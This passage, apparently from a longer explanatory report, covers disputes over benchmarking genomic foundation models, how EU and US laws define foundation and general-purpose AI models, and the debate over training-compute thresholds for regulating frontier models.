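where each y is a list of gene activities on a logarithmic scale. It assumes that the two effects simply add up, and it uses no data on pairs at all. Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error.

The additive rule can't predict interactions, where two genes together have a surprising effect, and predicting them is a main reason for wanting a better model. The researchers found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possibilities. No model was better at finding them than a baseline that always predicts no change from the control.

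They also tested single genes that were absent from training. Here the baselines were the average response to all training perturbations and a linear model:

predicted activity = b + g W p

For each measured gene, b is its average activity and g is a list of 10 numbers that represents the gene. p is a list that represents the perturbed gene, and W is a 10 × 10 grid of weights fitted to the data. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat either baseline.

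The researchers also used this linear model for a frozen-embedding test, replacing g with embeddings from scGPT or scFoundation, two of the foundation models. With these embeddings, the linear model predicted better than the average response did, and at least as well as scGPT with its own prediction layers. But it did not consistently beat the linear model that had learned g from the training data. The best method took p from perturbation experiments on a different type of cell. Pretraining on perturbation data therefore helped more than pretraining on ordinary cells, which added only a little.

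The comparison is limited because three of the five foundation models were not designed for this task, all four datasets came from cancer cell lines, and the researchers capped fine-tuning at three days. However, they asked the original developers to check their code.

### Replies on metrics and models

The main rebuttal concerns how the researchers measured error. Suppose every perturbation causes a shared response s, such as general stress, plus a specific response d. Always predicting s gives a squared error of |d|². A model that predicts s + d + e, where e is unrelated noise with |e|² = 1.5|d|², has a larger squared error of 1.5|d|². But its predictions of the specific response have a correlation of 0.63 with the truth, while always predicting s gives no information about how perturbations differ.

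In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues checked 13 metrics on 14 datasets to see whether each clearly separated a prediction that should score well from an uninformative one. Squared error often failed this test. On the metrics that passed, deep-learning models beat the average, no-change and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive one. The original critics took the proposal seriously enough to present it at a November 2025 workshop for industry, in slides posted by the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL).

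The metric can't be the whole explanation, however. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that for most genes, scGPT's predictions did not vary with the perturbation. A prediction that stays the same contains no information about perturbations, whichever metric is used. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that scGPT's predictions drifted towards the population average as fine-tuning continued. The study tested 13 methods on 25 datasets, and none transferred consistently to new cell types.

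Cole and colleagues replied with different models and more data. Like the earlier study, they found little advantage for foundation models on its dataset of gene pairs. On a larger collection, with four cell lines and about 2,000 perturbations each, some embeddings did much better. For one cell line, the best embedding closed 77% of the gap between the average-response baseline and the limit set by experimental error.

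That is strong evidence that better embeddings help, but it only partly supports the paper's title. The ten best sources of embeddings all drew on existing knowledge, such as databases of protein interactions or written descriptions of genes. Models pretrained on cells, including scGPT and Cole's own AIDO.Cell, beat a simple statistical baseline but did not beat those ten sources. Whether "foundation models" performed best therefore depends on whether a network trained on a protein-interaction database counts as one. The larger AIDO.Cell models did better than the smaller ones, which is some evidence that size helps.

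The 2026 results still depend on the metric. *OCCAM* (2026) introduces a model that ranked first among five trained models in 8 of 12 comparisons, but in only 5 of 12 once the researchers included simple baselines. The model was better than every other method at telling perturbations apart, but in one cell line all five trained models had average errors of 0.14 to 0.20, at least ten times a simple baseline's 0.014.

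Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) identified a separate problem in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*. Many methods predict one profile per perturbation, and evaluation software copies it to match the number of real cells. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, the copying makes a standard test statistic 7.6 times larger without adding any information, so tiny predicted effects look significant. In their benchmark, designed to limit this problem, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that used a catalogue of gene functions performed best. The same method with scFoundation's embeddings came second, which suggests that the pretraining was useful, though less so than the catalogue.

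*Where Simple Baselines Fail* argues that asking whether deep learning beats simple baselines is the wrong question, because benchmarks mix easy and hard cases. In about 40% of its evaluations, a simple baseline captured nearly all the available improvement. An average over such a benchmark partly measures how many of its cases are easy.

### A poor foundation model, or none at all

A model that loses to these baselines could be a poor foundation model or not one at all, depending on whether the label describes a model's purpose or means that the model works.

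The Stanford researchers meant the label to describe function, and Stanford HAI wrote that foundations are "neither good by default nor should be assumed to be good". On that reading, scGPT can count as a foundation model even if it is unreliable to build on.

Others think a model has to show that it deserves the label. *NABench* calls success at transfer "a hallmark of a true foundation model", and Kishore and Navaneethan require models to demonstrate it. Alfasly and colleagues suggested that pathology models should earn the name through performance.

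If the label is a description, the genomics results show that genomic foundation models often lose to simpler models. If a model has to beat the baselines to qualify, the losing models don't count as foundation models. "Foundation models beat the baselines" is then true by definition, and nobody can use the term to report how often the approach fails.

A model can also lose its lead over a baseline when the baseline improves. MOMENT's forecasting error of 0.550 was far below automated ARIMA's 0.896, but almost equal to tuned autoregression's 0.551. Under a strict rule about beating baselines, MOMENT might have lost the label because someone had improved a much older method.

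The descriptive reading is more useful, but it needs a minimum standard. The particle-physics review's condition that pretraining must improve performance on a downstream task would do. The random-parameter comparison tests this condition, so it helps determine whether a model is a foundation model at all, while the tuned baseline helps determine whether the model is good.

A model can benefit from pretraining and still be less accurate than a simpler method, as NuTime shows. Of the seven time-series models, NuTime gained the most from pretraining, 5.2 points on average, and it beat its random versions on 21 of 26 datasets. But on the 24 datasets that every method completed, its accuracy averaged 65.3%, against 75.4% for ROCKET, a much simpler method that uses random filters. ROCKET is probably the better choice for someone who only wants to classify time series.

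### What a misleading label costs

Reviewers risk accepting the label as an excuse for missing comparisons. BERT beat earlier supervised methods by such a wide margin that language researchers could reasonably stop comparing new models with them. Xu and colleagues found researchers in other fields dropping these comparisons before their own models had shown a similar lead. A reviewer can at least ask for the random-parameter comparison, which usually takes little compute because it needs no new pretraining.

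Buyers may pay for adaptability that a product doesn't have. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data*, a guide for choosing models in healthcare, includes TabNet among the foundation models it scores but notes that TabNet doesn't support the same pretraining and transfer as transformer-based models. A hospital that expected to adapt TabNet with a few hundred patient records might find that it needed enough data to train a model from scratch.

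The label also doesn't indicate whether a model has been clinically tested. Kishore and Navaneethan write that, to their knowledge, every autonomous system US regulators have cleared to screen for diabetic retinopathy is task-specific. A prospective trial supported the 2018 authorization of the first, IDx-DR. In a non-exhaustive review of literature up to December 2025, they found no randomized evaluation of a foundation model in diabetes care. A hospital that assumed the foundation model was the safer choice could therefore pass over a product with much better evidence.

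## Legal definitions: which criteria were written into law

Lawmakers define foundation models to establish which developers have legal duties, so a company must be able to work out in advance whether a definition covers it. Since 2023, politicians in Europe and the United States have produced at least six definitions, all of which echo the Stanford report. Three include a parameter count, but none of those three is in force.

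### Six definitions

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add foundation models to the draft of the EU's AI Act. It defined them as models trained on broad data at scale, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. This was Parliament's position for negotiations with the member states. The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models" instead.

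President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, applied to "dual-use foundation models". These had to have at least tens of billions of parameters. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Two months after Biden's order, Representative Don Beyer introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* in the US Congress. It never passed, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct. Beyer and two colleagues introduced a successor, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, in March 2026. By August, the legislation tracker LegiScan listed no action on it beyond referral to a House committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027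 unless it becomes law first.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took over the European Parliament's wording almost unchanged.

| Text | Data | Self-supervision | Parameters | Range of tasks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, June 2023 | broad, "at scale" | no mention | no mention | designed for generality of output, adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks | never became law |
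| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | broad | "generally" | at least tens of billions | applicable across a wide range of contexts | revoked January 2025 |
| US bill, December 2023 | broad | "generally" | "generally" at least one billion | applicable across a wide range of contexts | defunct |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | may be a large amount | possible, not required | one billion, in a recital only | significant generality, competent at a wide range of distinct tasks | in force, definition unchanged by the 2026 amendment |
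| California SB 53, 2025 | broad | no mention | no mention | designed for generality of output, adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks | in force since January 2026 |
| US bill, March 2026 | broad | "generally" | "generally" at least one billion | designed for generality of output, with a wide range of contexts, tasks or outputs | referred to committee |

None of these texts sets a minimum amount of data or a method for deciding whether data are broad. The order and the two bills keep Stanford's wording that the model "generally" uses self-supervision, and they add a criterion for parameter count. Parliament and California leave out both self-supervision and parameter count, and add a requirement that the developer designed the model for generality. Under that requirement, a company whose single-purpose model turned out to have many uses could argue that it had not designed the model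 for generality.

The one-billion-parameter cutoff, which would exclude BERT and CLIP if applied strictly, comes from the American bills. Under their definition, a foundation model "generally contains" a billion parameters, so BERT's 340 million would count against it but not necessarily disqualify it. Biden's order had no such qualifier, but "tens of billions" is also imprecise, and a lawyer could have argued over whether a model with 15 billion parameters qualified.

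The 2023 bill also copied the order's clause about dangerous tasks into its definition of "foundation model". The clause made sense in the order, where "dual-use" described a dangerous subset of foundation models, but in the bill it meant that a harmless model could not be a foundation model, however many uses it had.

Beyer's 2026 bill corrects this by separating what a foundation model is from who has to comply. A company has duties only if its model meets at least one of four conditions:

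- it is good at tasks that could pose a significant risk, for example to security, public health or civil rights, or someone could easily modify it to be
- it has more than 10 million monthly users
- people download it more than 10 million times a month
- its training took more than 10²⁶ operations

Under the 2023 bill, 30,000 monthly users would have been enough for a company to be regulated. The new bill therefore counts more models as foundation models but would probably regulate fewer companies.

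SB 53 works in a similar way. Its definition of a foundation model has no numbers, but its duties apply only to developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Disputes over whether the training data were broad are unlikely above the compute threshold, because almost any model that expensive to train will have many uses. The vague part of the definition would matter only if someone spent that much on a narrow model, such as one for driving cars.

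Federal rules may replace California's law. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reported that the White House had released a national AI framework intended to override state laws, and that AI companies wanted a single set of federal transparency rules.

### From adaptable to competent

The difference between the AI Act's definition and Stanford's matters for specialist models. Under the Stanford definition, a model qualifies if people can adapt it to many tasks. Under the Act, a model qualifies only if it "displays significant generality", is already "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems.

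GPT-3 could meet both standards because it takes on new tasks from prompts. RETFound's encoder turns a retinal photograph into lists of numbers, and it can't diagnose anything until someone trains a classifier on them. Read literally, the Act's definition doesn't count the tasks that other people could train RETFound to do. The word "competently" also excludes the crude autocomplete program that Uuk and colleagues described, which could finish a complex report, but only badly.

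Parameter count appears in recital 98, one of the numbered explanations before the Act's articles. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital is not a rule in itself. Recital 98 states that models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should be considered general and competent at many tasks. It treats size as evidence of generality but doesn't require it, so a smaller model can still qualify by what it can do.

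Inferring generality from size is reasonable for language models but fails for some specialist models. Prov-GigaPath has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on 1.3 billion image tiles of tissue. It fits the recital's description, but it only produces representations of pathology slides.

### The case against "broad" and "wide" as legal terms

An appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation*, published a few weeks after Parliament's vote in 2023, explains why the Stanford criteria are hard to turn into a rule. It starts from standards that legal scholars have proposed for definitions of regulated AI. Under these standards, a definition should cover everything that needs regulating and nothing else, and it should be precise, understandable to non-experts, easy to apply and flexible enough to accommodate technical change.

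The appendix adds its own standard that a developer should be able to tell before training whether the rules will apply. Some of the paper's proposed rules cover training, so a definition based on tests of the finished model would apply too late. This favours criteria that describe the development process, such as data, algorithms and compute.

Neither of Stanford's two main criteria does well by these standards. The paper counts data as broad if they cover many useful tasks, so Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, would qualify, and a set of weather records would not. Its example of a model with a narrow range of tasks is one that only generates music. A regulator would also need a rule for the models that fall between these easy examples. Even the music model might write advertising jingles, film scores and practice pieces, and someone would have to decide whether those are three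 tasks or one.

Courts routinely apply vague standards, such as "reasonable" care, without a formula. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges this but suggests that a regulator could improve on a vague definition by publishing a list of features. The list might name types of model, such as language models built on the Transformer design, or behaviours, such as competently answering questions on many subjects. A planned model would count as a foundation model if its developer could expect it to have any of the listed features.

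A list of designs is easy to check before training but would need regular updating, and developers could avoid it by changing their designs. A list of behaviours lasts longer, but before training a developer can only predict whether the model will have them. The paper concludes that none of these approaches is fully satisfactory.

Because the paper is about rules for dangerous models, it also needs a way to distinguish them from other foundation models. One option is a compute threshold. Another is to regulate only models that are likely to be more capable than the best model already shown to be safe. That would narrow the rules as regulators learned more, but the comparison is hard to make in advance. A new model might use less data and computation than the safe one and still be more capable because of a better algorithm. The regulator would need to know which differences mattered, and developers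 may consider that information too sensitive to share.

### The European Commission's 10²³ test

The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, faced the same problem when it had to explain the Act's definition to developers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject a list of tasks or abilities as unworkable, because the models and their uses vary too much. Instead, the guidelines combine a number with a short list of outputs. A model is presumed to be a general-purpose AI model if

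- its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP, and
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission chose compute because it combines parameters and training examples in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. It based the cutoff on the recital's parameter count, setting it at roughly the amount of compute that developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data.

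The conversion is loose, as the Commission's own examples show. It estimates the training compute of eight unnamed models with very roughly a billion parameters each, using the 6ND formula for most of them. One has 3.8 billion parameters and learned from 3.3 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

Another has only 600 million parameters but learned from 36 trillion tokens:

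C = 6 × (6 × 10⁸) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

The smaller model is above the cutoff and the larger one is below it. A minimum of one billion parameters would instead include the larger model and exclude the smaller one.

The draft cutoff was ten times lower, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission explains that several of the models used for the lower figure came from universities and research non-profits, which it did not consider typical of the models the Act should cover.

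The Commission justifies the condition on outputs by arguing that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video generators usually do less, but includes those that work from text because they can produce such varied images and videos.

### Models that pass the number but are too narrow

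The test is only indicative. A model that passes is still outside the definition if, exceptionally, it lacks generality, and a model that fails can still be inside if it has it. The guidelines illustrate this with single-purpose models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the cutoff:

| What the model does | Type of output, as the Commission sees it | Why the model is outside the definition |
|---|---|---|
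| Transcribes speech | counts (text) | too narrow |
| Reads text aloud | counts (speech) | too narrow |
| Sharpens low-resolution images | counts (images) | too narrow |
| Fills in damaged parts of images | counts (images) | too narrow |
| Generates music from prompts and lyrics | counts (sung words) | too narrow |
| Generates sound effects | counts (poor-quality speech) | too narrow |
| Plays chess or video games | doesn't count | wrong output, and too narrow |
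| Models weather or physical systems | doesn't count | wrong output, and too narrow |

The two image examples don't quite fit the test, because its wording covers images generated from text, and a model that sharpens a photograph starts from an image. The Commission nevertheless treats both models as meeting the test, then excludes them as too narrow.

*Frontier AI Regulation* had used almost the same example of a music generator two years earlier, and the Commission classifies it the same way, by judging that making music is a narrow set of tasks. In six of the eight cases, this kind of judgement overrides the result that the compute figure and output type would suggest. The guidelines give no method for making that judgement. Most developers can use compute instead of deciding how wide a range of tasks has to be, but the hard cases still depend on that decision.

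One argument for the test is that a developer of an ordinary language model can get a likely answer with one multiplication, and these exceptions are mostly easy to recognize. The Commission also describes compute as an imperfect proxy and says it may use benchmarks later. Its guidelines do not bind developers or the courts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, although the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

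For scientific models, the output condition matters more than the compute threshold. Physics models such as Poseidon and GPhyT would normally not qualify, however much compute their developers used. Neither would a pathology encoder such as Prov-GigaPath, although it fits the recital. A pathology model that also wrote reports would generate text, so its classification would depend on its compute and on whether writing pathology reports is too narrow a task.

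### RETFound measured against 10²³

RETFound is a convenient test case because its developers published their hardware and training time. The Commission's guidelines give a formula for estimating compute from such figures:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of processors, L is the training time in seconds, H is the most operations each processor can perform per second, and U is the fraction of that peak it achieves on average.

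RETFound's pretraining took 14 days on eight Nvidia A100s, or 112 A100-days. Fourteen days is 1,209,600 seconds. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training. If all eight had run at that speed throughout, with U equal to 1, the total would be

C = 8 × 1,209,600 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 1 ≈ 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is about 3% of the Commission's cutoff of 10²³ floating-point operations. The same eight processors would have needed about 15 more months at full speed to reach it.

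The real figure must be lower, because no training run keeps its processors at their peak. At the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its own A100 example, RETFound comes to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A rough estimate from the network's design is lower still. The encoder has 303 million parameters and processed about 723 million images, counting repeats, with 49 visible patches in each. Treating each patch as a token gives

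C ≈ 6 × (3.03 × 10⁸) × (7.23 × 10⁸ × 49) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The small decoder adds a little to this. The difference between the two methods suggests that the processors ran well below full speed for much of the two weeks, perhaps while waiting for images to load. The Commission wants estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer near the cutoff would have to find out which figure is right. The difference doesn't matter for RETFound because even its upper estimate is far below the cutoff.

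RETFound also fails the output condition, because it generates neither language nor pictures from text. It could come under the Act's definition only as an exception, and it would be a weak candidate because it covers one organ and has mostly been used to classify images. It is therefore almost certainly not a general-purpose AI model in European law, although its developers and many ophthalmologists call it a foundation model.

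### Duties for a model inside the definition

A company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market has to do the following, according to the European Commission:

- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, data, testing and energy use, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties
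- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the company is based elsewhere

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters and design public, don't have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks, with no exemption for open-source models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is in this group.

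The second duty on the list is closest to the original idea of a foundation. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that a base model's defects spread to everything built on it. A company building on a base model can't check for such defects without knowing how the developer trained and tested it.

People who adapt a model rarely take on these duties. Under the guidelines, they become providers of a general-purpose model only if their changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Llama 3 8B was trained with 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold would be 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. To reach it, a hospital fine-tuning the model on medical notes would need about 80 times the upper bound on RETFound's pretraining compute. Even then, the hospital would only have to document its own changes and new training data.

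The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, reworded the definition of a safety component and added definitions of two sizes of company, but did not change the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

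Official technical standards would give developers a firmer way to show they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models and was instead referring companies to a voluntary code of practice.

### Specialised medical models

A medical model outside the definition can still face strict rules, depending on its intended use. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, predicting or monitoring disease. The size of the network, the breadth of its data and the method of pretraining do not affect this classification.

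RETFound's encoder is offered to researchers as a general tool for retinal images and has no medical purpose by itself. If a company adds a classifier and sells the result to detect diabetic retinopathy, the product is a medical device and the company is its manufacturer. The same would be true if the product were built on a small task-specific network.

The regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device or the manufacturer's quality system before the product goes on sale.

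Software that analyzes tissue slides generally comes under a companion law, Regulation (EU) 2017/746, because it examines samples taken from the body. That law puts software for diagnosing cancer in class C, the second highest of four classes, and class C software also requires assessment by a notified body.

These classifications also matter for a separate part of the AI Act, which treats an AI system as "high-risk" if it is itself a medical device and needs assessment by a notified body. Its provider will have to manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and test for accuracy and robustness. A retinal screening product would therefore be high-risk even though the encoder inside it is not a general-purpose AI model.

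The 2026 amendment postponed these duties for products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. A product already on sale by then will be exempt from most of them unless its manufacturer significantly changes the design. The amendment also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product laws give equal protection, so that manufacturers don't have to meet the same requirement twice.

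The July 2026 amendment moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's list of product laws where most of the Act doesn't apply directly, but left medical devices where they were. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would change that list further and simplify the two medical-device laws.

American rules also depend on intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended for diagnosis as a medical device, whatever kind of model it contains. When the agency authorized IDx-DR in 2018, it created a category for retinal diagnostic software in class II, its middle risk level. A company that built a similar product on RETFound would have to show the FDA that the product worked, whether or not RETFound counts as a foundation model.

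In practice, the European definition affects what suppliers must tell companies that build medical products. If these companies use a general-purpose language model, its developer normally has to tell them about its abilities and limits. From August 2028, if they buy a specialist encoder for a high-risk product, the AI Act will instead require a written agreement with the supplier about the information they need. Suppliers are exempt if they release the encoder under a free and open-source licence, unless it is a general-purpose model. A manufacturer that builds on an open-source retinal or pathology encoder will therefore be responsible for the finished product but have no right under the Act to information from the people who trained the encoder.

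## Training compute as a substitute for size, and the dispute over the cutoff

A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so lawmakers who wanted extra rules for the riskiest foundation models could not sort them by use, as medical-device law does. The definition in Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned tens of billions of parameters, but the duty to report to the government depended on training compute, with a cutoff of 10²⁶ operations. The main laws since then, in Europe and several American states, also rely on compute.

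### Why compute replaced parameters

Unlike parameter count, training compute reflects the amount of data, as the 6ND formula shows, and developers differ widely in how much data they use. Chinchilla had about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio,

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

and a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP at about 290 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B had 1,875 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with only 30 billion parameters would reach the same total.

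Developers can also lower the parameter count after training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the fullest defence of compute cutoffs, gives the example of pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters without necessarily making it less capable. Pruning doesn't change how much compute the original training took.

Companies can estimate compute before training starts, and they have good reason to, because they must budget for thousands of processors. An early estimate matters for rules that apply during training, such as a requirement to protect the model from theft. Outsiders can check the figure too. A thousand A100 processors running at full speed would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, and a cloud company that rented them out would know how many were used and for how long without seeing the model's design or data.

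### The cutoffs now in law

The EU and California use different cutoffs, with different consequences:

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | more than 10²⁵ FLOP | more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Legal effect | the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" | the model is a "frontier model" |
| Main duties | notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents |
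| Extra duties for large companies | none tied to revenue | above $500 million in revenue, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks |
| Exceptions | the developer can try to show that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the cutoff | none for individual models |

New York's RAISE Act originally covered more models, including some distilled ones. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced those provisions with California's language. Illinois has also adopted the 10²⁶ figure.

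### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that compute predicts risk indirectly, because compute predicts a model's loss (its average prediction error), loss predicts what the model can do, and what it can do predicts the risk. Each link is imperfect, so the whole chain is weaker than any one of them. If each link had a correlation of 0.9, with independent errors, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.9³, or about 0.73. The real figures are unknown, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

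Their answer is to use compute only to decide which models need a closer look. A crude measure like compute should trigger fairly cheap duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. The test results should then determine which costly protections the developer needs. A developer should be able to drop precautions it has already taken if the tests show they are unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments work similarly. They first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and a fuller study follows only if it does.

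This is a good argument for having a compute cutoff, but it gives little help in choosing one. Heim and Koessler accept that a low cutoff will cover harmless models and a high one will miss dangerous ones. They also concede several weaknesses that any cutoff would have.

One is training after the main run. Fine-tuning and similar improvements can add as much ability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. A model pretrained with 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore match an unimproved model pretrained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler still recommend counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. That reason may no longer hold for models that get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The AI Act's recitals include later training in the total, as well as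 compute used to generate synthetic data.

The usual cutoffs also miss specialised biology models. Tools that predict protein structures, for example, generally take about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models. Biden's order had a separate cutoff of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether such a cutoff makes sense, because data quality matters more for these models and many more organisations could afford to cross it.

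As developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute, a regulator has to lower the cutoff to keep covering them. But smaller companies and universities can then build such models too, so a lower cutoff would put the duties on organizations less able to meet them.

### How many models the cutoffs will cover

A fixed cutoff covers more models every year as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly the number will rise. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

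| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast starts from the total compute used for AI, which Kumar and Manning assume will grow about 4.1-fold a year. That figure is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with weights they acknowledge are subjective. They assume that 40% of the total goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, they assign about 90% of the training compute to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, and about 9% to those in the next tenfold range down. The largest single run takes between 5% and 50%. They then fill each size range with randomly chosen models until the compute runs out,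 and repeat the whole forecast 1,000 times.

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to the years 2020 through 2023, their intervals contained every observed count. They treat this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is a weak test because they had used data from the same years to set the method's assumptions. The medians are also probably too low, since the database includes only notable models. But the EU's duties will not apply to every model in the count, because companies release some only outside the EU, such as in China.

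They also examined a cutoff that moves with the largest training run. If it covers every new model within a factor of ten of the largest, the median forecast stays between 14 and 16 models a year. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the largest run uses M operations, which is 16% of the year's training compute, and the average model within a factor of ten of it uses 0.4M. The number of models in that range is then

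0.9 × (M / 0.16) / (0.4M) ≈ 14

M cancels out, so the number doesn't depend on how large the models become.

By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and two with more than 10²⁶, in line with the forecast for that year. Epoch AI later projected roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, figures cited by the Center for Data Innovation. The 2027 figure is broadly consistent with Kumar and Manning's medians of 24 for the end of 2026 and 47 for the end of 2027.

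But neither projection is a count, and even lists of existing models depend partly on outside estimates, because companies often keep their training compute secret. If those estimates were typically three times too high, a list of models above 10²⁶ would actually be a list of models above about 3 × 10²⁵. In December 2026, Anthropic gave a reason to suspect such errors.

### Leading models below 10²⁶

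Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wrote on X that these models included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish also confirmed that the figure includes training after the main run.

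Anthropic had hinted at this before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) reported that, according to the company, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. But he also reported that future models would be much bigger, so many readers could reasonably have assumed that the leading models of 2026 would all be far above the cutoff.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that the strongest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶. He previously guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 series, but now thinks versions 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10²⁶.

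Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. A standard way to describe their effect is

effective compute = actual compute × efficiency

where efficiency is 1 for some older method. If a new method is three times as efficient, a model that used to need 3 × 10²⁶ operations needs only 10²⁶. If efficiency then kept tripling every year, the compute needed for the same ability would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ in about 2.1 years. These rates are only illustrations, but they show how a model could match last year's leader while falling below a cutoff that the leader had crossed.

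Some of these gains come from network design, and the benefit can grow with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a mixture-of-experts model is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense network at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. In such a case, the advantage would barely show in small experiments, and the companies with the largest training runs would gain the most.

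Distillation can also lower the figure, because the small model's own training takes relatively little compute. The small model can therefore fall above or below the cutoff depending on whether a law counts any of the large model's compute.

Anthropic's disclosure is a serious problem for defining the frontier as 10²⁶. California's law doesn't treat a model below that figure as a frontier model, even if it is more capable than any competitor. The disclosure is less of a problem for using compute as a first filter, since a lower cutoff might still catch these models. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a low cutoff is harder to enforce. The user backslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would fail if smaller, unmonitored ones could train dangerous models.

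### The dispute over 10²⁵

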